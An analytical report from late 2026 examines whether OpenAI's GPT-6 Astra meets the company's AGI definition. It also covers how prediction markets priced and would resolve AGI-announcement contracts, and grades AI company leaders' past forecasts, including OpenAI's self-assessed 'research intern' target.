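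A proper test would sample several thousand hours of work at random from a country's payroll, weighted by pay. The system and an ordinary worker in that job would both do each assignment, and judges would compare the results without knowing which came from the system. Some assignments would have to last for months. As far as is publicly known, nobody has run such a test on any model.

No one has shown that Astra meets the Charter definition, and the available evidence suggests that it does not. An internal system may be closer to meeting it than Astra's results suggest. Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score on the Remote Labor Index has doubled about every three months, though he warns against projecting this forward. If OpenAI's models kept that pace from Astra's 20.8% in early September, one would pass 50% in the last week of December. That would still be only half of the projects in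 one index, far short of half of the economy.

### Why Astra might already qualify

People who think AGI has arrived can point out that these tests compare Astra with a specialist in every field at once. No human could complete most of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects, because nobody is a professional architect, animator, game developer and data analyst. An average adult would probably complete almost none. If AGI means the general ability of one human, a system that completes 50 of the projects and contributes to new theorems has surpassed it.

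They can also argue that low scores reflect the setup more than the model. A change in how Astra kept its reasoning between turns raised its ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Perhaps some of its failures at office work would disappear as easily with better tools and a few weeks of adjustment. The newsletter Latent Space used Astra to build model benchmarks, manage budgets and collect human ratings. This cost $100 over two days, for work that Latent Space valued at $200 to $1,000 a day. The newsletter concluded that OpenAI has a model that can automate much of the company's own AI engineering.

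Some observers have accepted the label with reservations. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* judged that Astra meets a definition the research firm had published 13 months earlier, so the firm did not write the definition to fit the model. But that definition covers only the first of four stages and requires a system to be effective in a specific domain "under close supervision", which is nearly the opposite of the Charter's "highly autonomous". Mowshowitz reports that Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI and "jagged AGI".

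### Why it probably does not

Comparing a system with the average adult works for a definition of AGI based on general ability, but not for the Charter's. To outperform humans at a job such as architecture, a system has to outperform the people who do that job, not the average adult.

Reliability is the other main problem. On about a third of METR's 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Astra may well be more reliable than GPT-5, but it still made serious mistakes in Epoch's tests.

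Small error rates add up in long tasks. A worker who gets each step right 97% of the time and never catches a mistake will finish a 20-step task without error only 54% of the time. People make mistakes too, but they usually catch some of them. Astra, by contrast, mistook the evidence of its token budget error for a discovery. Better tools might have prevented the error, but a large part of being "highly autonomous" is recognizing when something has gone wrong.

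People sometimes also cite employment figures as evidence that AI can't yet do most jobs. *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (Orrell, 2026) summarizes a survey in which 78% of firms used AI but executives saw almost no net effect on employment over three years. This is weak evidence about Astra, which had existed for only a few weeks of that time. Companies also take years to reorganize around a new technology, and the first effects may be easy to miss. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) suggests that these effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than unemployment.

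Epoch's own work is a better example of how the change might look. It dropped the basic task of making simple charts from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Its staff now partly automate that task. A person still has to find and fix the errors in the other tasks.

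## How did prediction markets and forecasters score the claim?

Traders were betting on whether OpenAI would announce AGI long before Altman gave TIME a date. From late 2025 to June 2026, they put the chance of an announcement before 2027 at 11% to 16%. Their reaction to Altman's prediction and to Brockman's briefing is unknown. As of 6 December, searches have found no price, proposed resolution or dispute from after 26 August. However, the markets' written rules show what traders would have had to argue about. They also show that neither of the two main markets tests Altman's prediction.

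### From a price to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade shares in the answer to a question. On Polymarket, a Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 14 cents means traders collectively give the event a 14% chance, as Polymarket's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025) explains. Someone who thinks the chance is 30% expects to make money on average by buying at that price. Such buying pushes the price up, and selling by people who think the chance is lower than 14% pushes it down.

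The Yes price only approximates the probability of an announcement, partly because a bet ties up money. In June, a No share cost about 88 cents. A trader who believed the chance of an announcement was 10% would expect that share to pay 90 cents on average, a gain of 2.3% after almost seven months. She could earn about as much in a savings account, so she had little reason to bet, and the Yes price could stay slightly too high.

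Prediction markets also need someone to decide what happened. At Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, staff apply the contract's rules. Polymarket uses a system called UMA. A proposer from an approved list posts an answer with a deposit, and the answer stands if nobody challenges it within a short period. If a dispute continues, people who hold UMA's cryptocurrency vote on the answer, and those with more tokens get more votes. Voters don't need to know anything about AI, and they may own shares in the market they are judging.

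### The prices before August

The earliest figures come from The Information, which reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders saw an 11% to 15% chance of OpenAI announcing AGI "next year". Polymarket opened its contract for 2026 on 28 October 2025, so the report must date from the last nine weeks of 2025. Later prices were similar.

| Date | Market | Chance of an announcement before 2027 | Money traded so far |
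|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Kalshi and Polymarket | 11–15% | Not reported |
| About the end of February 2026 | Kalshi | 16% | Not reported |
| Early April | Kalshi | 15% | Not reported |
| 14 May | Polymarket | 14% | $68,632 |
| 18 May | Polymarket | 14% | $68,800 |
| 3 June | Polymarket | 12% | $78,330 |
| Mid-June | Polymarket | 11.5–13% | $78,000 |

The February price is from Octagon AI, which tracks Kalshi's markets. The April price is from Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, which lists the same contracts, and the 3 June price is from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026).

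A steady price implies that traders' expectations were rising slightly, because the time left for an announcement was shrinking. If traders had put the chance at 15% on 1 January and considered an announcement equally likely on any day, the price should have fallen to about 9% by 3 June, when 211 days remained, but it was 12%. In a market this small, a difference of three percentage points could easily be noise.

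The Polymarket contract was very thinly traded. Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026) recorded $10 of trading in the 24 hours before its snapshot on 18 May, and cautioned that the probability was a soft estimate because small orders could move it. Struct, which tracks Polymarket trades, counted 504 traders by mid-June. Its 25 latest entries covered about six days and totaled less than $300. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million.

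An OpenAI employee who knew an announcement was coming could have bet on it, and The Information reported that companies were scrambling to stop staff from using confidential information this way. But the Polymarket contract had only about $9,000 of open orders, so an insider could not have won much. Its low price is therefore weak evidence of what OpenAI's staff expected.

One reason given for the low price was also out of date. In May, the market summary on Polymarket's page cited an independent panel that would have to verify any claim of AGI. The April revision of the Microsoft contract had apparently made that panel irrelevant, and Polymarket's rules never required its approval. Anyone who bet on No because of the panel was counting on an obstacle that did not prevent Brockman's statement in September.

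Similar questions for earlier years resolved No. Octagon AI lists that outcome for Kalshi's 2024 and 2025 contracts. Polymarket's 2025 contract had the same wording as its 2026 contract. It attracted $358,000, several times as much as the 2026 contract had by June, and its last Yes shares sold for a tenth of a cent, according to Struct.

### Who has to say it?

The markets' rules differ on who can make the announcement. The first two rows of the table below show the markets on OpenAI before 2027. The other two show markets from Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions that users write.

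| Market | What has to happen | Who has to say it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, before 2027 | An announcement that OpenAI has created AGI | OpenAI "or an official representative of the company" | A proposer, then UMA's token holders if there is a dispute |
| Kalshi, before 2027 | An announcement that OpenAI has attained AGI | OpenAI | Kalshi's staff, from OpenAI's own information |
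| Manifold, OpenAI in 2025 | A claim to have achieved AGI | OpenAI or a top executive, "such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman" | Normally the user who wrote the question |
| Manifold, AGI before 2027 | Someone creates AGI and announces it publicly | Anyone | Manifold's moderators |

According to the rule Solflare reproduces, Kalshi's market for the 2029 deadline resolves to Yes if OpenAI "announces that they have attained AGI", with the "outcome verified from OpenAI". The contracts with earlier deadlines presumably differ only in the date. The market's title is about when OpenAI will *achieve* AGI, so someone who sees only the title and the price could easily mistake a 15% chance of an announcement for a 15% chance that OpenAI will achieve AGI.

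Polymarket's rule is longer but harder to apply. It makes information from OpenAI or its official representative the primary source, and adds that "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". It does not specify what happens if the two disagree, which is partly why ClearMarket gave the contract a C for clarity. Orrery rated the risk of a disputed resolution as low, but only because it found no obvious warning signs in the market's metadata. ClearMarket's concern proved justified on 3 September, when OpenAI published a launch post that did not claim AGI while several headlines reported that the company had.

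### Would Brockman's remarks count?

As OpenAI's president, Brockman has a good claim to be an "official representative", and Polymarket does not require a written statement. A trader holding Yes shares could quote "I think we're there" and cite the headlines.

A trader holding No shares could answer that Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and that journalists had not agreed on whether it was also OpenAI's position.

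An earlier remark by Altman also supports No. The Polymarket contract was already open when Altman, who is at least as official a representative as Brockman, told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI. The contract was still trading at 12% to 14% in May and June, so the remark had not resolved it to Yes. The precedent is inexact because Altman hedged the remark and soon took it back, but it suggests that traders and proposers expected something firmer than a loose remark from a senior executive.

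No is therefore the better answer under Polymarket's rule, though the wording is loose enough that a vote could go either way. Kalshi's rule is easier to apply because it counts only an announcement by OpenAI, not an executive's own view.

Manifold's *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* would probably have resolved Yes if Brockman had made the same remarks that year. The question names him as someone whose claim would be enough. It came from a low-confidence prediction on the technology podcast *Hard Fork*. One trader argued that OpenAI could not declare AGI for years because of the reported $100 billion profit condition. Another replied that "they just have to claim it". The second trader was right about the rule, because a claim can meet it even if the claim is false or has no effect under a contract.

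Question writers can prevent many disputes over what counts as an AGI claim by setting precise rules. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether any national government would declare by 31 July 2026 that someone in its country had achieved AGI. Its rules required an official source, the term "AGI" or its full form, and a clear claim of achievement, such as "we have achieved AGI". Brockman's statement that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" uses the term but does not clearly claim that AGI has been achieved, while "I think we're there" is closer to a claim but omits the term.

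Polymarket traders had to estimate how people would interpret such a remark as well as what OpenAI would do. Suppose that in June a trader saw a 4% chance of a formal declaration and a 30% chance that an executive would make an ambiguous remark instead. If she thought voters had a 30% chance of counting that remark, she would price the contract at 4% + (30% × 30%) = 13%, with 9 of the 13 percentage points depending on voters counting an ambiguous remark.

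Kalshi's contract should be cheaper than Polymarket's, since an executive's ambiguous remark is less likely to count on Kalshi. But Kalshi's known prices were higher, at 15% and 16% in the spring, compared with 12% to 14% on Polymarket a little later. Perhaps few traders read the rules closely, but the prices are from different months, and the markets may have been too small to reflect the difference in rules.

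### How one sentence changes the score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened:

Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

| Forecast of an announcement | Score if the market ends No | Score if it ends Yes |
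|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.001 | 0.941 |
| 13% | 0.017 | 0.757 |
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 90% | 0.810 | 0.010 |

A forecaster who said 13% in June will score well if Polymarket's contract resolves No and badly if it resolves Yes. If OpenAI publishes nothing clearer before 31 December, the resolution could depend on whether a few voters count "I think we're there" as an announcement. The forecaster could therefore score badly despite having judged OpenAI's technology and plans correctly.

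One result could not show that 13% was a bad forecast, because events that a good forecaster rates at 13% should still happen about one time in eight. If 13 out of a hundred such events happened, the forecaster's average Brier score would be (0.13 × 0.757) + (0.87 × 0.017), or about 0.113. That is much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, even though 13 of the individual scores would be very poor.

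### Forecasts of AGI itself

Questions about the technology got lower probabilities than questions about an announcement. In May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* put the chance at 3%, while Polymarket's traders gave OpenAI a 14% chance of announcing AGI. Any true announcement by OpenAI or a rival would satisfy Manifold's rule. If both prices are roughly right, traders must have thought an OpenAI announcement would probably not convince Manifold's moderators.

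The comparison is rough because people bet differently with play money and because prices can depend on who resolves the question. The user who wrote Manifold's question has left the site, so moderators will decide the result. One trader suggested that an earlier fall in the price came from people realizing that moderators would be more conservative. The moderators have also tied the question to a companion market on the year AGI arrives, so it will resolve No if that market resolves No for 2026 and every earlier year.

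An account that describes itself as three copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, trading on their own, also argued for No, using the agents as evidence. Its post said they could find mispriced weather bets and coordinate with one another, but could not learn from mistakes without writing notes, and had to rebuild their working memory from those notes whenever it filled up. Brockman would find this objection much less persuasive because he considers a notepad good enough.

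Metaculus users enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines their forecasts and scores each user's record. *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* (RyanBeck, 2024) covered any major laboratory, not only OpenAI. By November 2025, 371 forecasters had put the chance at 1%, and Metaculus resolved a tournament version as No. Searches turn up no 2026 version of the question. A Metaculus list from July 2026 also includes a narrower question on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI.

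In June 2026, the roughly 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus's best-known AGI question collectively estimated that AGI would arrive in December 2032, six years after Altman's deadline. On a separate question about who would develop AGI first, Metaculus users gave Alphabet, Google's parent company, 33%, Anthropic 26% and OpenAI 22%. These figures are from before the strongest evidence for Altman's view appeared, including Astra, the Navier–Stokes result and most of the year's other mathematical discoveries. They may have changed a good deal since.

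### Why no market tests the TIME prediction

The markets on OpenAI resolve on whether the company announces AGI, not on whether it has a system Altman would call AGI. If OpenAI has such a system but doesn't announce it, both contracts will resolve No even though Altman was right. Polymarket's contract will resolve Yes if voters accept Brockman's remarks, but that would not show that Altman considers any of OpenAI's systems AGI.

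Manifold's question on AGI before 2027 also requires a public announcement, and its moderators would apply their own idea of AGI rather than Altman's.

The forecasts closest to the claim came from AI models. In late August 2026, Opper, a website that compares several models' answers to the same question, showed their estimates of the chance that someone would achieve AGI by the end of the year, explicitly including systems that are not public. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 estimated 3% to 5%, and three other models estimated about 10%. According to the accompanying summary, a private laboratory could plausibly reach "an internal milestone it regards as AGI". However, the models had no inside information about OpenAI, and their estimates were for a system that matches competent humans, which may be a higher standard than Altman's.

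Searches turn up no named human forecaster or analyst who gave the TIME prediction itself a probability or a verdict. One may still appear, since some people keep records of dated claims about AI. AI Forecast Ledger, whose news page is *The Wire* (2026), is one site that does this.

The lack of a suitable market is part of a wider problem. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander asked why prediction markets had not changed public debate more, and suggested that perhaps Polymarket and Kalshi "don't have the right questions". One of the big questions he had in mind was whether building ever larger models would lead to AGI. Market rules for that question are much harder to write than rules about a press release.

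Some people have bet on AI's abilities instead. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet on ten tasks, decided by a panel of judges. Gary Marcus, the skeptic, will give $2,000 to charity if AI systems can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, will give $20,000 if they can't. At those odds, Brundage would need to be about 91% confident of winning for the bet to make sense on money alone. A company can't affect the result by how it words an announcement. But the bet runs a year past Altman's deadline and doesn't depend on what he thinks, so it can't test his prediction either.

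A market on the TIME prediction would have to depend on Altman's opinion. For instance, it could resolve Yes if, by 31 March 2027, he has said publicly, and meant literally, that OpenAI had an internal system by the end of 2026 that he would call AGI. The extra three months would allow for a late judgement. The market would still resolve No if he didn't share his opinion, so a Yes would be much better evidence of what he thought than a No.

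## How accurate have AI company leaders' predictions been?

AI company leaders' best-known predictions for 2025 all missed their deadlines, though parts of them came true during 2026. OpenAI's predictions for 2026 have done better, partly because they were more modest and partly because OpenAI graded the main one itself. Outside forecasters have made plenty of mistakes too, and many of them underestimated progress, especially in mathematics.

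### The predictions and their results

The table covers Altman, Brockman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, xAI founder Elon Musk, and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis. "Late" means the prediction came true, at least in part, after its deadline. The results are as of 6 December 2026.

| Who and when | Prediction | Deadline | Could anyone check it? | Result |
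|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human, probably | End of 2025 | No agreed measure | Missed |
| Amodei, October 2024, and Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", as early as 2026 (Amodei); in late 2026 or early 2027 (Anthropic) | Early 2027 | Partly: a detailed description but no test | Still open |
| Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce | End of 2025 | Partly | Missed; late in software |
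| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months | September 2025 | Only after deciding whose code to count, and how | Missed; probably late at leading AI companies |
| Hassabis, March 2025 | AGI in five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 | Not without a definition | Still open |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI's systems "may be able to make small new discoveries" | End of 2026 | Yes, by experts in each field | Met |
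| Altman and Pachocki, October 2025 | An AI "research intern" | September 2026 | Only by OpenAI | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Altman and Pachocki, October 2025 | A full AI researcher | March 2028 | Depends on the definition | Still open |
| Brockman, April 2026 | AGI "within the next couple of years" | About spring 2028 | No agreed test | Impossible to score |

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work by itself on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. Anthropic was more specific in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 would satisfy part of this description, but the tests of unsupervised office work suggest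 that AI systems do not yet meet the rest.

### Missed, or only late?

Altman made his prediction about agents in the same January 2025 blog post in which he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. OpenAI's own researchers are a good test of the prediction, since few people have better access to agents or more reason to use them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher still made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, days after Altman's deadline. Until June, the company's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked, but by mid-August they ran for about three times as many.

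So even at OpenAI, agents did not change the typical researcher's work in 2025, but they did within about eight months of the deadline. Brockman put the turning point a little earlier. In April 2026 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the models released around December 2025 raised the share of "your tasks" that AI could do from about 20% to about 80%. He was giving his impression, mostly of programming, and had not measured this.

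Amodei's prediction about code is harder to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, charitably interpreted it as a claim about Anthropic alone. Seven months after the prediction, Amodei in effect told Marc Benioff of Salesforce that it had come true at Anthropic, but Redwood concluded that it had not. Amodei had also said that AI might be writing essentially all code within 12 months, or by March 2026.

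Counting lines can also mislead. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of graded forecasts, marks Amodei's as "False in the relevant sense" and comments that the number of lines is not a relevant metric. Suppose a programmer who used to write 1,000 lines a month still does, and an agent adds 9,000 lines of tests that nobody would have written before. AI now writes 90% of her code, even though she does as much programming as before.

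The prediction has probably now come true at the leading AI companies, even in a stricter sense. Pachocki typed all his code by hand until about 2025. In March 2026 he said that AI could do experiments in a weekend that used to take him a week of coding, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*. But he would not yet let it design a whole complex system. Nobody has shown that AI writes 90% of the world's code.

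Musk's prediction looks worse. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Altman said in August 2026, eight months after the deadline, that the smartest people were still about as smart as the smartest models, though he thought this was about to change. This is only his opinion, and intelligence has no single scale, but he had a commercial incentive to rank the models above people if he thought he could.

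One of Altman's predictions was too cautious. In October 2025 he wrote on X that OpenAI's systems might make small discoveries in 2026 and big ones in 2028. OpenAI's results on prime numbers would have been enough to meet the 2026 prediction, but its unreleased system also solved the Navier–Stokes problem. That is a big discovery, so in mathematics the 2028 prediction came true more than a year early.

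A year's delay matters much more to someone who relied on the date, such as an employer who stopped hiring junior programmers in 2025, than to someone who wants to know where the technology is going. If Altman's prediction of an internal AGI were as late as these predictions, it would come true during 2027.

### OpenAI's research intern

On 28 October 2025, the same day as its new agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI announced two targets for automating AI research. Pachocki said the company planned to have a system by September 2026 with the abilities of a research intern, able to significantly speed up human researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*. By March 2028, it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run its own projects. Altman added on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and that "we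 may totally fail at this goal".

Altman offered the 2028 target as an alternative to arguing about AGI. He wanted to say what an automated researcher means "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. This was an improvement because most people know roughly what an intern or a researcher does. But as far as is known, OpenAI did not say in advance what tests the intern would have to pass.

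OpenAI's leaders then described the system in different ways. In March 2026 Pachocki said people would be able to give it tasks that would take a person a few days. A month later, when Kantrowitz asked about the automated researcher due in the fall, Brockman described a system that would do "the full end-to-end of what one of our research scientists does". That is far more than an intern does, and he may have been thinking of the 2028 system. But just before that, he had compared it to a junior researcher who will probably go down a useless path if left alone too long.

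On 6 September 2026, three days after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is close to Pachocki's description in March, so OpenAI did not obviously weaken the goal. But it is much weaker than Brockman's description and does not mention hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

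Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The measurements do not settle the matter, because most of them show how much OpenAI's researchers used agents, not how good the agents' work was:

- The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000.
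- For every eight-hour day that a person worked, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days.
- Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown significantly.

The second figure measures how long OpenAI's agents ran, not what they produced. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, described it as more than three days of research output for each day of human work. An agent that runs for 24 hours adds three eight-hour days to the total, even if it produces nothing useful.

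OpenAI also measured how often agents succeeded, which is more relevant. It used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them, and excluded uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July. However, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work. Eight hours is also well short of the "few days" in OpenAI's definition.

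OpenAI published a follow-up, subtitled "The jagged frontier", on 18 November. By then, agents were finishing 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

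A 46% success rate on three-hour tasks is far from enough for independent work. If a three-day project consisted of eight such tasks and an agent could not recover from a failure, it would finish the whole project about once in 500 attempts (0.46⁸ ≈ 0.002). The real rate would be higher, because agents can correct some of their mistakes and a person can step in after a failure. Even so, "under human direction" is an important part of OpenAI's definition.

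The November figures don't prove that OpenAI was wrong to declare success. Human interns fail at many tasks too, and researchers probably give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down. The definition requires only that the system *can* carry out such tasks and sets no minimum success rate, so a rate of 46% doesn't settle whether OpenAI met it.

Outsiders can verify little of this because they can't see OpenAI's logs, the tasks its researchers assigned or the classifier's decisions. They can test the public models, as Epoch AI did with its own staff's work. But that test and the six-day research experiment required more independence than OpenAI's definition does, so the poor results are weak evidence against the claim. A fairer test would give the system and human interns the same fifty assignments, each lasting two or three days, with the same amount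 of supervision.

The prediction was also partly a plan, because OpenAI could assign staff and computing power to building the research intern. No company can do the same for a prediction about the whole economy, so we should expect OpenAI to meet targets for its own work more often.

The 2028 target will raise the same problem of definition. In March 2026 Pachocki described a system of many agents that could tackle problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, and even economics and politics. In its September post, OpenAI wrote about an automated researcher that works under human supervision on deep learning and alignment. OpenAI may have been covering only part of the plan, but a system could meet that description and fall far short of Pachocki's.

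### The AI Forecast Ledger

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the independent site AI Forecast Ledger, scores what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. For each one, the site writes a rule for what would count as success and collects dated sources, usually with archived copies. Two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check the verdicts blind. Each entry has a change history that shows when the site revised a grade.

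On 4 September 2026 the ledger contained eleven predictions. Five had a final verdict, and only one of those had come true. Of the other six, three were marked as on track and three as pending, including Hassabis's estimate. The ledger did not include Altman's prediction of an internal AGI, which TIME had published nine days earlier.

The four misses were Altman's prediction about agents, Amodei's about code, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and one from 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. None of the three predictions by company heads came true.

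This sample is too small to tell us much about anyone's skill. A forecaster who is right half the time would still get at most one right out of five about 19% of the time, and none out of three 12.5% of the time. The site also collects attention-grabbing predictions, which tend to be about dramatic change soon, so a chief executive's correct forecast of a modest improvement would probably never be listed.

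A prediction's grade also depends on the rule used to grade it. Hinton predicted that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", and advised people to stop training radiologists. The ledger graded this prediction largely by whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021. It had not, since their number in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That growth makes Hinton's advice look bad, but it does not show whether software can read a scan better than a radiologist can, which is what he predicted.

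The ledger records one hit, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned about AI, with predicting that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A Google DeepMind system did reach the gold standard that year, with 35 points out of 42. But Yudkowsky had put the chance at only "at least 16%", in a bet against Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had put it at 8%. Yudkowsky deserves credit for being closer, but the hit is less impressive than it looks because neither man had said that a gold medal was likely.

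### How outside forecasters have done

No published study seems to have scored company leaders and outside forecasters on the same questions. The closest evidence is separate records of outsiders' forecasts, which show errors in both directions.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, graded 69 of its own forecasts made between 2018 and 2025. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48% came true in full. That rate isn't comparable to the ledger's one in five, because the report chose its own predictions as well as grading them. A forecaster who chooses what to predict can get a high score by picking things that are nearly certain.

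Epoch AI compared forecasts of particular benchmark scores with the results at the end of 2025. On FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the best result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, forecasters expected 60% and the best system reached 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The forecasts were good for a period of such rapid change, and the clear errors were underestimates.

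Other forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply over three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), a self-assessment by the AI Futures Project, found that the measures it could quantify had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about a year and a half. This is similar to the delays that affected Altman's and Amodei's predictions for 2025.

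Skeptics have also made correct predictions. Gary Marcus predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction correct.

Outsiders were most clearly too cautious about mathematics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions, how likely an AI was to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts said 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Ground News' *A Tournament Tried to Test How Well Experts Could Forecast AI Progress* says the experts in a tournament of this kind were "all wrong". Company leaders' predictions in 2022 were a better guide to what AI would do in mathematics over the next four years, but a worse guide to its effect on offices, most of which changed little.

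Brockman gave Kantrowitz a plausible reason for this difference. He said OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks it could measure, and began with mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Tasks such as writing a good poem are much harder to grade, and therefore harder to train for. If he is right, forecasters should expect fast progress on work a machine can check, and be more careful about predicting it for other work, which makes up much of the economy.

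### Errors about adoption

Altman has blamed some of his mistakes on slow adoption of AI. In May 2026 he told a conference in Sydney that OpenAI's leaders had been "roughly right" about the technology since the launch of ChatGPT but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He said he was delighted to be wrong. He had sounded less pleased earlier that year when he called the spread of AI "surprisingly slow", a remark Fortune (2026) took from the New York Times.

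Altman was more specific in August, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra that came out three days before TIME published his AGI prediction. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected rapid disruption, with the software business "up for grabs right away" (Windows Central, *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). But customers kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, concluding that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web pointed out that he did not say how far off the timelines were, or which of OpenAI's forecasts he now thought were wrong.

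Altman's own habits support his argument. He told Senra that he still goes through his inbox by hand, although he has a better way to do it. In Sydney he said he had an AI answer some of his messages, with a note that it was "Sam's AI", but went back to answering some himself because he found that people care about dealing with a person. If the head of OpenAI still works this way, an insurance company could easily take years to change how it handles claims.

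Although adoption has been slow, almost 49% of American adults now use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026). But Altman mostly predicted changes in how employers organize work, and that can stay the same even when employees use chatbots every day. OpenAI made a similar observation in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), writing that "not much about the world changed" when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test by holding a conversation like a person.

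Inertia is also a convenient explanation for someone who sells AI, because it implies that customers were slow to adopt a product that was ready. But Altman's prediction about agents went wrong partly because the agents weren't good enough. When the Remote Labor Index came out in late 2025, the best AI agent completed only 2.5% of its freelance projects to a professional standard. Even a company eager to replace its freelancers with agents that year would have failed.

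Altman offered Senra a third explanation, which puts more of the blame on the industry. He compared AI with smartphones before the iPhone, when most of the technology existed but nobody had put it together in a form that changed people's behavior. He called this "mostly a product failure". Amodei had been harsher the week before, writing that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered on their promises.

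OpenAI could have an internal AGI in December even if no other company changed anything, so the mistake about adoption that Altman admitted in August is not a reason to doubt his date. Errors about capability are a reason to doubt it, and his record there is mixed. Agents developed later than he predicted, while progress in mathematics came sooner.

### Claims too vague to fail

Some predictions have avoided failure mainly because of their wording. Altman wrote that agents *may* join the workforce in 2025, which would be literally true even if no agent did any work that year. The ledger ignored the "may" and graded whether the event happened. That seems fair, because readers reasonably took the sentence as a forecast, but Altman could fairly reply that he never said it was certain. A stated probability would have settled how much the miss should count against him, since a miss is unremarkable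 at 30% but serious at 90%.

Hassabis's estimate has a different weakness, which is that its deadline is still years away, so it has been neither confirmed nor missed. People often describe it as more sober than Musk's and Amodei's, and it may prove to be the best of the three. But if AGI arrives in 2027, his estimate will also have been wrong, because it put AGI too late.

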